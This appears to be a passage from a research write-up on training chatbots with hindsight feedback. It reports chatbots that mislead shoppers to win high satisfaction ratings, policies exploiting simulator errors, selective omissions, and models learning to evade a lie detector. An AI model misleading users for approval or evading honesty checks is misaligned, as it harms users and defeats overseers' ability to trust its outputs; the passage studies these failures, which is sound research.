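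They measured the result with a score they called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In the television example, C scores 1 and A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

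| Training method | Labels | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Chatbots trained on immediate labels almost always satisfied the simulated shoppers but usually misled them. A purchase can't score below −1, so the shoppers' average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. On average, they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight labels raised average utility to 0.18, which is still far from 1.

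With immediate labels, PPO did more damage than DPO. PPO keeps generating new responses and reinforcing the high-scoring ones, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so PPO has more chances to find claims the judge favors. One comparison can't establish that this is the reason, but the result is what we would expect if the argument about surviving errors is right.

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots, based on Llama 3 8B, with 200 people. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given:

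| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. Those ratings alone would not have shown a developer that one chatbot was misleading most of its customers. The people in this test evaluated the chatbots and didn't supply the training labels, so the test confirms the effect of hindsight on the model but doesn't show that human raters would give equally useful labels.

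The researchers checked the AI rater against people in ten scenarios, and its preferred store matched the majority choice of 30 participants every time. This is encouraging, but a rater that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still get ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

### Simulated consequences

Real consequences make poor training data for many questions because, for example, a developer can't give people the wrong dose of acetaminophen to see what happens. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate what the user does and how it turns out. But the simulated outcome is also model output, and may be as wrong as the response it is supposed to test.

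They answer that even an inaccurate simulator can remove one problem. When a rater predicts how useful some advice will be, the prediction depends partly on how the chatbot described the product. The simulator will still make mistakes, but the developer can keep the conversation out of its prompt so that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

One of their experiments supports this. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the much smaller model they were training, the PPO version's utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate labels.

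The argument covers persuasion but not shared errors. If the simulator treats 5 grams of acetaminophen a day as safe, the simulated patient will be fine and the wrong answer will get a good label. Training can also lead the policy to choose advice that exploits the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain supplement cures insomnia, the policy will get more reward for recommending it, however plainly it words the recommendation.

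Shopping is an easy case because the answer is already in a table. The simulator only has to report whether the television has 8K resolution, which makes the hindsight label much like one from a rater with an answer key. Legal or medical advice has no such table, so the simulator would have to predict outcomes that experts may disagree about.

Raters with partial hindsight also miss omissions. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The shopper bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. The utility is 0.81, so the loss is small, but the rater can't penalize the omission without learning about the cheaper model. Raters miss selective quotation for the same reason.

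Some consequences also take a long time to appear. The paper includes a bound on how much a rater can misjudge the difference between two chatbots by looking only N steps ahead:

maximum error = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward at a single step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum error is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A person can judge a television's resolution on the first day, but may need most of those 50 steps to find out that a pension plan is bad.

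### Policies trained on aided and unaided labels

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained one policy on labels from raters with an aid and another on labels from raters without it, then compared how often the two policies were correct. CriticGPT's effect on the finished model also remains untested.

The hindsight experiment is the closest substitute. The same AI rater labeled the same task with and without knowledge of the outcome, and policies trained on each set of labels were measured against ground truth. The results show that better-informed labels can greatly improve a policy in a simple setting, but not how much human raters would gain from a search engine, which gives them evidence to interpret rather than the answer.

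*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge according to a formal model of how people form preferences, then learned reward functions from their labels and those of an untrained control group. The trained group's labels fit the model significantly better. The training did not target the correctness of answers, so the study is evidence that training can change how raters judge, but not that it makes them more accurate.

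Other work gives the judge a lie detector, a program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a response is a lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with one can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. In the one example the paper analyzes in detail, the detector's output depended heavily on whether the response was true, but also partly on incidental features, and the researchers were able to write a response by hand that exploited those features. Reinforcement learning may also lead a model to exploit them.

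A comparison of aided and unaided labels would therefore need a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the aid. If raters use web search and the researchers grade the trained policy with the same search engine, a policy that has learned to make claims the search can't refute will look accurate. The researchers would also have to measure d and s again on the trained policies' responses, since an aid that exposes 80% of errors before training may expose far fewer once the policy has trained against it.
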